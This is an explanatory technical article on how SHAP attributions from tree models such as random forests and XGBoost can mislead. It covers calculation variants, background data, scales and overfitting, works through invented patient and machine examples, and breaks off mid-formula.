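# Reading SHAP values from tree models when the model overfits or the data are thin

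## What SHAP values are and how they are read

SHAP values, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divide one prediction of a model among the inputs, or features, that produced it. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 30% and its average prediction is 10%, the SHAP values divide all 20 extra percentage points among age, blood pressure and the other features. Each share is the feature's SHAP value, or attribution. SHAP values are the usual way to explain models built from decision trees, including models that predict deaths, injuries and mechanical failures. Readers need some idea of how a tree model calculates its predictions, because oddities in the trees also affect the attributions.

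Take an invented population of 20,000 patients in which the risk of some serious event follows a simple rule. Everyone starts at 0.07. A certain rare drug adds 0.50, and being over 70 adds 0.05. One patient in a hundred takes the drug, half are over 70, and the drug is equally common in both age groups. If events occur exactly as often as the risks imply, the records look like this:

| Group | Patients | Events | Risk |
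|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or younger, no drug | 9,900 | 693 | 0.07 |
| Over 70, no drug | 9,900 | 1,188 | 0.12 |
| 70 or younger, on the drug | 100 | 57 | 0.57 |
| Over 70, on the drug | 100 | 62 | 0.62 |

That makes 2,000 events in 20,000 patients, an average risk of 0.10.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of splits. Each split compares one feature with a threshold (age above 70, or not) and sends the case down one of two branches. The branches end in leaves, and each leaf has a leaf value, which is the prediction for every case that reaches it. In a risk model, the leaf value is the share of training cases in that leaf that had the event. In a model of a continuous quantity, it is usually the mean of that quantity among the training cases in the leaf.

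*Decision Trees*, from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes an algorithm that grows a tree by trying every feature and every threshold between neighbouring values. It keeps the split that leaves the outcomes on each side most alike, then repeats the search inside each branch. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step without checking whether a worse one would allow better splits later. In the invented population, the algorithm splits on the drug first. The gain from a split, measured as a fall in variance, is the share of patients on one side, times the share on the other, times the squared difference in risk. For the drug that is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.50², or about 0.0025. For age it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05², or about 0.0006. The algorithm then splits both branches on age, and the four leaves hold the four risks in the table.

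This tree is right because the sample is large and the example leaves out chance variation. Real records contain chance variation and usually dozens of other columns. Without a stopping rule, the algorithm can keep splitting on height, postcode or admission number until every leaf holds a single patient and has a value of 0 or 1. The tree then reproduces its training data perfectly but does badly on new patients. This is overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data that do not hold in new data. The standard guards are a limit on the tree's depth and a minimum number of cases per leaf. scikit-learn suggests trying a minimum of five first, but notes that one is often best for classification with few classes.

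A random forest deals with the problem by averaging many deep trees. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) trained each tree on a bootstrap sample, a set of cases drawn at random with replacement from the original training cases. Some cases appear several times in a sample, and about a third, called that tree's out-of-bag cases, do not appear at all. Breiman also considered only a few randomly picked features at each split, which makes the trees less alike and lets more of their errors cancel. On a letter-recognition data set with 15,000 training cases, the individual trees misclassified 19.8% of the cases they had not seen, and the forest of 100 trees misclassified 3.5%.

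Out-of-bag cases also provide a test of the forest that takes little extra computation. For each training case, one can combine the predictions of the trees that were not trained on it, roughly a third of the forest, and compare the result with the actual outcome. Breiman cites evidence that this error estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set the same size as the training set. The forest's ordinary prediction for a training case does not provide such a test, because about two-thirds of the trees were trained on that case.

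Breiman also proved that a forest's error settles to a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting. Forests can still overfit. The theorem concerns only the number of trees, and the trees themselves are typically deep ones that, according to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, "overfit individually".

Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost and LightGBM, instead builds shallow trees in sequence. It starts from a constant, here the average risk of 0.10, and fits each new tree to the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose every tree has one split and the method measures error by squared differences. Patients on the drug have an average risk of 0.595, so the constant leaves 0.495 unexplained for them, and the first tree splits on the drug. Boosting adds only a fraction of that tree to the model, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction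 for drug patients rises by about 0.05, leaving about 0.446 for the second tree to fit. The first seven trees all split on the drug. By then the remaining error on the drug is small enough that splitting on age reduces the total error more, so the eighth tree splits on age.

Here the number of trees does matter, because each one brings the model closer to the training data, including its chance patterns. The usual precaution is to track the error on held-out cases and stop adding trees once it no longer falls. This protects the predictions better than the explanations. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, points out that the error on new data tends to have a broad minimum, so quite different models score almost equally well. An overfitted model may therefore lose very little accuracy and still give extremely misleading explanations, which Loecher calls "interpretational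 overfitting". A good test score is thus only weak evidence that the attributions are sound.

### The Shapley formula

The rule for dividing a prediction comes from game theory. In 1951 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share the winnings of a team: let the players join one at a time, note how much each arrival adds, and average over every possible order of arrival. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, write the attribution of feature *i* as

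$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *M* features, and *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out *i*. The term *f*ₓ(*S*) is the model's average prediction when the features in *S* have the values of the case at hand and the others are unknown. The square bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature *i* becomes known and the features in *S* are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. When *S* is empty, *f*ₓ(*S*) is the model's average prediction over the comparison data, which is the baseline from which all attributions start.

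When features interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they become known. Lundberg and colleagues use a small tree that outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the baseline is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning about the fever first raises the average prediction from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In the opposite order the shares swap. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each symptom 30, which accounts for the full 60-point difference between the baseline and the prediction. When the researchers asked 34 online participants to divide the 60 points, an equal split was the most common answer, which is mild support for the rule's fairness on a tree with two features.

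Four properties of the result matter to a reader.

The baseline plus the sum of the attributions always equals the prediction exactly, a property known as local accuracy. So even when an overfitted model makes a wild prediction, the full difference between that prediction and the baseline is attributed to the features.

Features that are missing from the explanation receive nothing, a property with the plain name of missingness. It is mostly bookkeeping.

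The third property is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect on its output, that feature's attribution never falls. If the fever tree outputs an extra 10 whenever the patient coughs, cough alone gives 10 and both symptoms give 90. The baseline rises to 25, and the same averaging gives fever 30 and cough 35. An older method, by Ando Saabas, follows only the tree's own order of splits. Because the changed tree splits on cough first, that method cuts cough's attribution from 40 to 25, even though cough now has a larger effect. Lundberg and colleagues show that SHAP is the only additive method with all three properties, given the definition of *f*ₓ(*S*). That definition doesn't fully specify how to fill in the unknown features, and the two variants of TreeSHAP (the fast algorithms for trees) do it differently.

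A feature the model never uses gets a SHAP value of exactly zero. This follows from the formula when *f*ₓ(*S*) does not change as the unused feature becomes known, which holds in both TreeSHAP variants. In an example from the documentation of SHAP, the Python package that computes the values, the training data hold 100 cases with four features. Only the first feature varies, and the tree has a single split on it. For a case in which all four features equal 1, the first feature gets +0.5 and the other three get 0. No training case had a 1 in any of those three columns, so the tree could not have learned what effect a 1 there might have. The zero looks the same as it would for a feature that thousands of cases had shown to have no effect.

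Computing the formula directly is infeasible for models with many features, since 100 features form about 10³⁰ groups. TreeSHAP avoids enumerating the groups by tracking, in one pass down each tree, what proportion of the groups of each size would reach each leaf. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep, in 0.08 seconds. Speeds like this are why analysts now routinely compute attributions for entire datasets.

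### Two patients

If the model for the 20,000 patients has learned the true rule, its baseline is 0.07 + 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.10. The two effects add and the features are independent, so the order in which the features become known doesn't matter.

The first patient is over 70 and takes the drug, and the model predicts 0.62. Knowing that the patient takes the drug raises the chance of the extra 0.50 from 1% to 100%, so the drug's attribution is 0.50 × (1 − 0.01) = +0.495. Knowing the patient's age raises the chance of the extra 0.05 from 50% to 100%, so the age attribution is 0.05 × (1 − 0.50) = +0.025. The baseline and the two attributions add up to the prediction, 0.10 + 0.495 + 0.025 = 0.62.

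The second patient is also over 70 but does not take the drug. The SHAP value for age is again +0.025, and the value for the drug is 0.50 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.005. The prediction is 0.10 − 0.005 + 0.025 = 0.12.

The −0.005 is the difference in predicted risk between this patient, who does not take the drug, and the average patient, who has a 1% chance of taking it. Readers go wrong when they take it to mean that the drug has a small effect or even protects people. The same model, with the same 50-point hazard, gives the drug +0.495 for the patient who takes it and −0.005 for the patient who does not. Someone who sees only the second patient's explanation cannot tell that the hazard exists.

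### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot explains the prediction for one case. The reader starts from the baseline at the bottom and moves up row by row. Each bar shifts the running total to the right (red) or left (blue) by one feature's attribution, and the top row ends at the prediction. For the first patient, the age bar runs from 0.10 to 0.125 and the drug bar from there to 0.62. SHAP puts the rows with the largest attributions at the top.

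According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, the plot by default shows at most ten rows and merges the smallest attributions into one of them. In a model with 40 features, nine appear by name and the other 31 share a row, where positive and negative values can cancel. The second patient's −0.005 for the drug could easily be merged into that row.

The other default is that SHAP explains an XGBoost classifier's output in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A risk of 0.12 is −1.99 on this scale, a risk of 0.50 is 0, and a risk of 0.62 is +0.49. A total below zero means a risk under one half, which is true of nearly every patient when the event is rare. Bars of equal length can represent different changes in risk. An attribution of +0.5 raises one patient's risk from 0.50 to 0.62, but another's from 0.01 to only about 0.016.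 It helps to check the units on the axis before comparing bars from two explanations or quoting one as "percentage points".

A beeswarm plot, or summary plot, shows many cases at once. Each feature has a row, with one dot per case. A dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour runs from blue for a low value of the feature to red for a high one. Dots pile up where many cases have similar attributions. In the invented population, the age row has two equal piles, blue at −0.025 and red at +0.025. The drug row has 19,800 blue dots at −0.005 and, far to the right at +0.495, a small cluster of 200 red dots that represents the hazard.

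Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot for a model of mortality in 9,932 Americans followed for up to 20 years in a national health study. Age ranked first among the 14 features, with risk rising smoothly from blue to red. For systolic blood pressure, most dots lay near zero, but a long tail of people with high pressure stretched to the right. A bar chart would have hidden that tail because it shows only one average per feature.

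That average is global importance, the mean absolute attribution of a feature over the *n* cases:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |\phi_j(x_k)|$$

Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling. In the invented population, age scores 0.025 because every patient's age attribution is that size, whether positive or negative. The drug scores less than age, even though its effect is ten times as large. Beeswarm plots list features in this order by default. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation, this ordering favours broad average effects over rare, large ones, and the plot can be sorted by the largest absolute attribution instead. The drug then comes first, at 0.495 against 0.025. Safety work calls for both orderings, although a single freak prediction from an overfitted model can also put a feature at the top of the second.

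### Right about the model, wrong about the world

Every number so far describes a model. The invented model matches its world, so the numbers describe that world too. With a real model, an attribution can correctly explain a prediction that rests on a chance pattern or on no data at all.

Loecher studies one such case, in which tree models tend to give inflated SHAP values to features with many distinct values, even when those features are pure noise. Loecher mostly treats this as a bias to remove, but cautions at the end of the paper that "bias" is the right word only if the reader wants to learn about the underlying relationships in the data. For a reader who wants to understand the model, the effect is real, because the trees do split on those features more often. Loecher advises deciding first whether the importance measure should explain the model's output or the real-world outcome.

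Even careful authors slip between describing the model and describing the world. Lundberg and colleagues correctly write in one caption that high blood pressure in the young is more concerning "to the model", but elsewhere they read the long tails of the summary plot as showing that extreme measurements "can significantly raise your risk of death". The slip is harmless here because doctors have plenty of other evidence that high blood pressure kills, but it would be harmful for a feature nobody knew anything else about. In an example from the waterfall plot documentation, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers a person's predicted chance of a high income, more than having no capital gain at all. The documentation leaves the reason open and recommends looking more closely at the data and retraining on resampled cases before drawing a conclusion.

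Loecher warns that flawed explanations of medical predictions can have grave consequences. If a harmless feature is given false credit, investigators pursue the wrong cause. Missing a hazard can be worse, because nobody has a reason to investigate a feature whose attribution is zero. Suppose a hospital trains a tree on 300 patients from the invented population, three of whom take the drug, and sets the minimum leaf size at five. A split on the drug would leave at most three patients on one side, so the tree never uses the drug, and every patient's attribution for it is exactly zero. That zero correctly describes the tree, but in the full population, 119 of the 200 people who take the drug have the event, compared with 19 if none of them took it.

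## Choosing the SHAP calculation and the comparison data

The Shapley formula needs the model's average prediction when only some features are known. A decision tree can't evaluate a split on blood pressure without a blood pressure value, so TreeSHAP needs a rule for handling unknown features. Its two variants use different rules. In the invented population of 20,000 patients, both rules give the same attributions because the drug is equally common in both age groups. Most real features are correlated, and the choice of rule can then change an attribution's size, rank and even sign.

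### One small tree, worked both ways

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The paper labels the two features only *x*₁ and *x*₂, but the example is easier to follow if *x*₁ is a machine's temperature, *x*₂ is its pressure, and the output is a risk score.

| Temperature | Pressure | Training cases | Tree's output |
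|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 500 | 10 |
| Low | High | 250 | −5 |
| High | Low | 250 | −5 |
| High | High | 1,500 | 10 |

The tree splits on temperature first and then, in both branches, on pressure. The machine to explain has low temperature and low pressure, so its score is 10. The baseline is the average score over all 2,500 cases, which is 7, so the two attributions must add up to 3.

To explain a machine's prediction, the path-dependent calculation passes the machine's feature values through the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the machine's value. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases at that split that went that way. The tree stores the number of training cases in each branch, so the method needs no other data.

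Suppose only the temperature is known. The machine goes down the low-temperature branch, where 500 of the 750 training cases had low pressure, so the average is (500 × 10 − 250 × 5) / 750 = 5.

Now suppose only the pressure is known. The first split is on temperature, so the calculation follows both branches, with weights of 750 and 1,750 out of 2,500. In each branch it then takes the low-pressure side, which gives 10 on the left and −5 on the right. The average is (750 × 10 − 1,750 × 5) / 2,500 = −0.5.

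If temperature becomes known first, it changes the average from 7 to 5, a contribution of −2. If it becomes known second, it changes the average from −0.5 to 10, a contribution of +10.5. Temperature's SHAP value is the mean of the two, +4.25, and pressure gets the remaining −1.25.

That result looks odd because swapping the two features leaves the table unchanged, so nothing in the data or the predictions favours temperature. The asymmetry comes from the weights. When only the pressure was known, the high-temperature branch got a weight of 1,750 out of 2,500, although only 250 of the 750 low-pressure machines ran hot. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, trace the problem to the assumption, made at each split, that the splitting feature is independent of the known ones. Here the assumption distorts the weights at the temperature split but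 not at the lower split on pressure, where the counts come only from low-temperature machines.

The interventional calculation fills in the absent features with values from a case in a background dataset, rather than using the tree's stored counts, and runs the completed case through the model. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) describes the result as the answer to a contrastive question about why this case gets a higher score than the background case. The attribution is the average answer over the background data.

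With the 2,500 training cases as background, temperature's share works out as follows:

- Against the 250 machines with high temperature and low pressure, only the temperature differs. Changing it moves the score from −5 to 10, so temperature gets 15.
- Against the 250 machines with low temperature and high pressure, only the pressure differs, and temperature gets 0.
- Against the 500 machines with both low, nothing differs, and temperature gets 0.
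- Against the 1,500 machines with both high, lowering the temperature first moves the score from 10 to −5, and lowering it second moves the score from −5 to 10. The two contributions, −15 and +15, average to 0.

The total is 250 × 15 / 2,500 = +1.5. Pressure also gets +1.5, as the symmetry of the table demands.

### Identical predictions, opposite signs

Liu and colleagues then rearrange the tree so that it splits on pressure first. The four leaves and the prediction for every possible machine stay the same. The interventional values are still +1.5 each, but the path-dependent values swap, so the value for temperature drops from +4.25 to −1.25. An engineer reading the path-dependent values would conclude that this machine's low temperature raises its risk score in the first tree and lowers it in the second.

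More data would not help, because the path-dependent value for the first tree settles at 4.25, not 1.5, as the number of cases grows. In simulations with XGBoost models and two mildly correlated features (correlation 0.3), Liu and colleagues found that the error of the interventional values shrank as the sample grew, but the error of the path-dependent values did not.

A training algorithm can be about as likely to grow a rearranged tree as the original. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, give two trees that compute the same function and whose first splits reduce the variance by almost the same amount. For at least 27% of cases, the path-dependent attributions rank a different feature first in each tree. With the numbers from the example, those attributions are −0.49 and −0.25 in one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other,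 while the interventional values are −0.395 and −0.345 in both. A handful of extra training cases could therefore decide which tree the algorithm grows and which feature an investigator looks at first.

Filom and colleagues also prove that a single tree's split thresholds divide the space of possible cases into a grid, and that both kinds of SHAP value are constant within each cell. The interventional values depend only on the model's outputs and on how often cases fall into each cell. The path-dependent values also contain ratios of the counts along the tree's branches, so they depend on how the tree is arranged. The two agree when the features are independent. Otherwise, the path-dependent values do not converge to the interventional ones, or to those that use the true conditional distribution, even as the training set becomes very large.

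This choice matters more for some datasets than for others. Liu and colleagues fitted XGBoost models to 96 benchmark datasets and compared the importance of the main effects and interactions that make up SHAP values. In 33 datasets, the path-dependent method differed by more than 30% from the calculation with the full background data for at least one leading component. The other 63 had no difference that large, so a path-dependent plot is often roughly right, but readers can't tell from the plot alone whether it is.

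### What the software does by default

According to SHAP's *TreeExplainer* documentation, the default since version 0.47 has been "auto", which runs the interventional calculation if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise. Before that, the stated default was interventional. A paper that reports "SHAP with default settings" therefore does not identify which calculation produced its values. Another Python library, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent calculation.

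The same documentation page lists an "approximate" option, which runs Saabas's older, inconsistent method. According to the documentation, that method puts too much weight on splits low in the tree. Its output array has the same shape as real SHAP values, so the reader has to check the code to see whether the option was used.

The name "interventional" can also mislead. The calculation intervenes only on the model's inputs, by overwriting a number in a row of data and rerunning the model. The attribution does not predict what would happen if someone changed a patient's actual blood pressure or a machine's actual temperature.

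### Combinations that never occurred

Copying values from one case into another can create impossible cases. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, mention a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. A tree still produces an output for these cases, because every case ends in some leaf, but the training data don't constrain that output.

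Suppose a hospital gives the rare drug only to patients over 70. Of its 1,000 patients, 500 are 70 or younger and have a risk of 0.07, 400 are over 70 and not on the drug, with a risk of 0.12, and 100 are over 70 and on the drug, with a risk of 0.62. One tree splits on the drug first, then on age among patients not taking it. Another splits on age first, then on the drug among patients over 70. For a younger patient on the drug, the first tree would predict 0.62 and the second 0.07. Both trees still predict the correct risk for all 1,000 patients, because no younger patient takes the drug. The greedy algorithm would grow the first tree, but a random forest could easily contain the second, since it sometimes leaves the drug out of the features it considers for the first split.

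For an over-70 on the drug, both trees predict 0.62 from a baseline of 0.145, so 0.475 remains for the two features:

| Calculation | First split | Drug | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Drug | +0.4625 | +0.0125 |
| Interventional | Age | +0.3250 | +0.1500 |
| Path-dependent | Drug | +0.4625 | +0.0125 |
| Path-dependent | Age | +0.3000 | +0.1750 |

In the interventional calculation, age gets twelve times as much credit from one tree as from the other. The whole difference comes from the trees' predictions for younger patients on the drug, but everyone in the records who took it was over 70. The path-dependent calculation has the same problem, because when the drug is known and age is not, it also gives half its weight to the branch for younger patients. An age attribution of +0.0125 therefore isn't evidence that age hardly matters for patients on this drug.

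Such combinations are common. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real cases from artificial ones, then applied it to the mixed cases that the interventional calculation generates. It classified 54% of the mixed cases in a bike-rental dataset and 45% in a census dataset as outside the real distribution. Filling in every absent feature from a single fixed reference case raised these shares to 67% and 76%. The exact shares depend on the classifier and the chosen cut-off.

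Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, show that attributions can change greatly while predictions on real data barely change. They simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a true rule that outputs 1 when the first feature exceeds 0.5. They then estimated the region that holds 99.9% of the data and changed the classifier only outside it, in one version roughly reversing the rule there. Every version was at least 99.5% accurate on test data, yet the paper reports "drastically different" interventional Shapley values.

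A second experiment measured the distortion. The true output equaled the first feature, and the altered model added five times the second feature, again only outside the region where the data lie, so its test error was zero. In the unaltered model, the first feature had the largest interventional SHAP value for all 500 test cases. In the altered model, the second feature had the largest value for more than half of them, although it has no influence on the predictions for realistic cases.

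These models are formulas that the researchers altered on purpose, not trained trees, so the experiments show what is possible but not how often it happens. The possibility alone is a concern where someone has a motive to hide something. Taufiq and colleagues used an attack devised by Slack and colleagues to build a classifier for records of 6,172 criminal defendants. It relied on race alone for realistic cases and on irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. The interventional values ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race.

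The proposed remedy, ManifoldShap, averages only over mixed cases that fall inside the region of real data. On the defendant data, it never ranked an irrelevant column first. In the second simulation, it cut the share of wrong rankings from over half to about 10%. But it misranked the features for 4% of cases in the unaltered model, where the ordinary interventional values made no mistakes. Its results depend on how well the analyst estimates the region, and they get worse when strong correlations make it very narrow.

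Whether this counts as an error depends on what the reader wants to explain. Liu and colleagues point out that someone studying only the model may want to know how it behaves outside its training data. The altered models do use the second feature there, and an operator whose machines might one day enter that region should be told. A reader who wants to draw conclusions about the world, however, needs further assumptions to interpret attributions that draw on feature combinations that never occur. When features are dependent, the data alone do not determine the true relationship at those combinations.

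### Averaging over real cases only

The conditional calculation instead averages over cases that share the known values. In the hospital example, every patient on the drug is over 70, so the average includes no younger patients on the drug. The SHAP values are then +0.4375 for the drug and +0.0375 for age in both trees.

Those averages are hard to estimate from limited data. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two independent features. Its output is ten times the second feature, and it ignores the first. Among 100 observed cases, one has a first feature of 5, far above all the others, and a second feature of 1. Its prediction is 10, and the baseline is about 0. To estimate the average prediction when only the first feature is known, the calculation uses cases where that feature is 5, and the only such case is the one being explained. The estimate is therefore 10, although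 the true average is 0. The first feature gets all 10 points if it becomes known first and none if it becomes known second, so its SHAP value is about 5, half of the prediction, even though the model does not use it.

This is normal with continuous features, because few cases share an exact income or blood pressure. Analysts can group similar cases or train a second model to estimate the averages, but both add assumptions. Zhao and colleagues call the error from too few cases observation bias and the error from wrong assumptions structural bias, and argue that reducing one tends to increase the other. They tested the second-model approach by adding a column of pure noise in which about one value in a thousand was extreme. The second models had 15,379 training cases for the bike data and 32,561 for the census data, but the noise column still got high importance in both datasets for cases with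 an extreme noise value. The second-model approach is weakest on rare cases, which are often the ones a safety investigator most wants to explain.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP began as a shortcut to the conditional calculation, and Zhao and colleagues explain why it falls short. If a tree's only split is at 10, the method uses the average for all cases below 10 in place of the average for cases with a value of 8. This replaces a sparse group with a large one, but it treats unlike cases as alike.

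Even a perfect conditional calculation can give a nonzero value to a feature the model doesn't use, which some readers will not want. Suppose a model outputs its first feature, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a second feature agrees with the first 90% of the time. For a case in which both are 1, the formula that Taufiq and colleagues derive gives the unused second feature +0.2, out of a total of 0.5. Both TreeSHAP variants would give it exactly zero.

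Taufiq and colleagues consider it misleading to credit a feature the model doesn't use, but Zhao and colleagues want such credit. Their census data included both hours and minutes worked per week, and they criticise TreeSHAP for giving all the credit to hours. The two columns carry the same information, so an explanation of the world should treat them alike, while someone checking what the model uses would correctly report only hours. Neither paper is mistaken, but an analyst who reads a TreeSHAP zero for minutes as "working time is irrelevant" is wrongly treating a result about the model as a result about the world.

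### How the background data set the zero point

An interventional value of zero means "no different, on average, from the background cases". Changing the background changes what counts as zero. The invented population shows this with its original 20,000 patients, among whom 200 of all ages take the drug:

| Background data | Baseline | Drug value, patient on the drug | Drug value, patient not on it |
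|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 patients | 0.10 | +0.495 | −0.005 |
| The 19,800 not on the drug | 0.095 | +0.50 | 0 |
| The 200 on the drug | 0.595 | 0 | −0.50 |

The model is the same in every row, and the drug always adds 0.50 to the risk. If the background data come from a ward where everybody takes the drug, the drug's attribution for a patient on that ward is exactly zero. The attributions then explain why this patient's risk is higher than that of others on the ward. Everyone there takes the drug, so it doesn't contribute to that difference, and this background is a poor choice for finding out whether the drug is dangerous.

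The path-dependent calculation always uses the training cases as the comparison data, so the analyst does not choose them. This is convenient if the training cases resemble the people of interest. If the modeller added extra copies of rare events to balance the training data, the stored counts and the baseline both reflect that altered population.

The size of the background sample also matters. The *TreeExplainer* documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random cases. But according to the *Independent masker* documentation, this SHAP component, which fills in absent features, uses at most 100 cases by default. The package draws a random subsample from any larger set. Liu and colleagues also report that the package uses at most 100. An analyst can therefore supply thousands of cases without noticing that the explanation uses only 100 of them.

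That may be enough for common features, but for the rare drug the result depends heavily on which patients are sampled. A random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of containing nobody on the drug, which gives every patient not taking it a drug value of exactly 0. It has an 8% chance of containing three or more people on the drug, which makes that value −0.015 or lower. For patients on the drug, the same samples give values between about +0.48 and +0.50, so the large attributions hardly change, while those near zero can vary by a factor of three or more.

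According to Filom and colleagues, the mean squared error of interventional SHAP values typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of background cases. Zhao and colleagues found that the values stabilised at about 1,000 cases in both of their datasets, each of which has fewer than 20 features. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the results with 100 background cases and again with 200, then using more if the results differ. When a hazard is rare, it also helps to count how many background cases have it.

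### Probability or log-odds

By default, SHAP explains an XGBoost classifier in log-odds and a scikit-learn random forest in probability. For the forest, it also returns a separate set of attributions for each class. With two classes, the sets differ only in sign, so a reader who uses the "no event" set by mistake gets every sign backwards.

Whether −0.02 is close to zero depends on the scale. If the two patients over 70 from the invented population had their risks explained in log-odds instead of probabilities, with all 20,000 patients as background, the values would be:

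| Patient over 70 | Scale | Baseline | Drug | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the drug | Probability | 0.10 | +0.495 | +0.025 |
| On the drug | Log-odds | −2.26 | +2.55 | +0.20 |
| Not on the drug | Probability | 0.10 | −0.005 | +0.025 |
| Not on the drug | Log-odds | −2.26 | −0.026 | +0.30 |

An analyst who ignores SHAP values smaller than 0.01 would drop the second patient's drug value on the probability scale but keep it on the log-odds scale. The choice of scale also changes comparisons between patients. Age gets the same value for both patients in probability, but in log-odds it gets a larger value for the patient who does not take the drug. The baselines differ too. The log-odds baseline of −2.26 corresponds to a risk of 9.4%, not 10%, because averaging log-odds and converting the result to a probability is different from averaging the probabilities directly.

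SHAP values on the probability and log-odds scales differ greatly when events are rare. A feature that triples a risk from 0.001 to 0.003 adds only 0.002 on the probability scale, too little to see on a plot with a common axis, but it adds 1.10 in log-odds. A model of rare deaths or failures can therefore separate dangerous cases from safe ones very well even when all its probability attributions are tiny. Log-odds are better for finding features that multiply a small risk, while probabilities show how many extra events to expect.

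Log-odds attributions can't be reliably converted to probabilities one by one. According to the *TreeExplainer* documentation, the analyst should add up the baseline and all the log-odds attributions and then transform the sum, which gives the predicted probability but not each feature's share of it. To get shares on the probability scale, the analyst has to rerun the calculation with the "probability" option, which currently works only with the interventional method. The path-dependent method therefore gives attributions for an XGBoost classifier only in log-odds.

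### Which to choose, and what to write down

For most safety work, the interventional calculation is the better default. Its values depend on what the model predicts, so two models that agree everywhere get the same explanation, and the analyst can choose a comparison group that fits the question. However, it relies on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Before trusting an attribution, the reader should check which features are strongly related and whether the combinations make sense to someone who knows the subject.

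The path-dependent calculation is fast, and it works when the training data are no longer available. Liu and colleagues tested it on 20 trees of depth five, with 8,000 cases serving as both the background and the cases to explain. It took 0.09 seconds, against 295 seconds for the interventional method in a version of the package they had modified to accept the full background. Their own algorithm, FastPD, computed exact interventional values in 1.26 seconds, so speed is now a weaker reason to choose the path-dependent calculation, at least for shallow trees. Path-dependent values are fine for a first look at features that are nearly independent, but they are a poor basis for claims about the sign or rank of correlated features.

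Conditional values are appropriate for asking what a feature reveals about the outcome, whether or not the model uses it. Estimating them requires plenty of data near the case being explained, and the report should describe how the analyst estimated the averages. If the conditional and interventional values differ sharply, the features probably carry overlapping information, and it is safer to report on them as a group.

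Without a record of these choices, readers can't interpret an attribution near zero or reproduce a large one. Two sentences are enough: "We used interventional TreeSHAP (SHAP version 0.47) to explain the predicted probability of death within a year. The background was 1,000 patients drawn at random from the 20,000 in the training data; 11 of them were on the drug, and the baseline was 0.10." Authors are most likely to leave out the number of patients on the drug, but here readers need it to judge a SHAP value of −0.005 for the drug.

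## Checking whether the model has overfitted

Overfitting can affect SHAP values even when the analyst chooses the calculation method and background data carefully. Features with many distinct values, such as admission numbers, postcodes and exact measurements, are the most likely to get false credit.

### Why features with many values win splits

Suppose six patients reach a split in a tree, and three of them had the event. The algorithm can choose between two features, both unrelated to the outcome. One is the ward, with three patients on each of two wards. The other is the admission number, which is different for every patient.

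The ward allows only one split. In 90% of the possible arrangements, one ward has one event and the other has two, so the split reduces the variance by 0.5 × 0.5 × (1/3)², or about 0.028. The admission number allows five splits, and the algorithm keeps the best. Splitting off just the patient with the lowest number already reduces the variance by 1/6 × 5/6 × (3/5)², or 0.05, whether or not that patient had an event. The algorithm therefore chooses the admission number 90% of the time, although both features are noise.

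A feature's advantage grows with its cardinality, the number of distinct values it takes. The advantage is especially large for categories without a natural order, because the algorithm can group them freely. Ten categories can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and if the algorithm sorts the categories by their average outcome, it can find the best split by checking only nine. Adler and Painsky (2021), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, give the extreme example of an ID column with a separate category for every row, which fits the training data better than any real feature could.

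They also measured the effect on SHAP values in boosted models. Each simulated dataset had 6,000 cases and five features, and only one feature, with ten categories, affected the outcome. The event had a 70% chance in five of those categories and a 30% chance in the other five. Two of the noise features had 50 and 100 categories. The real feature should have received 100% of the global importance, but it received 55.3% in LightGBM and 90.0% in CatBoost, another boosting library. The trees were only three levels deep, so keeping trees shallow isn't enough to prevent this problem when a feature has many categories.

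### Deep trees and small leaves

With a minimum leaf size of three, the admission number in the six-patient example would also have only one permitted split, and its advantage over the ward would disappear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved a general result of this kind for impurity importance. This older measure adds up the variance reductions from all the splits on a feature, weighting each by the share of cases at that split. If *G*₀(*T*) is the total impurity importance of all the noise features in a tree *T*, then

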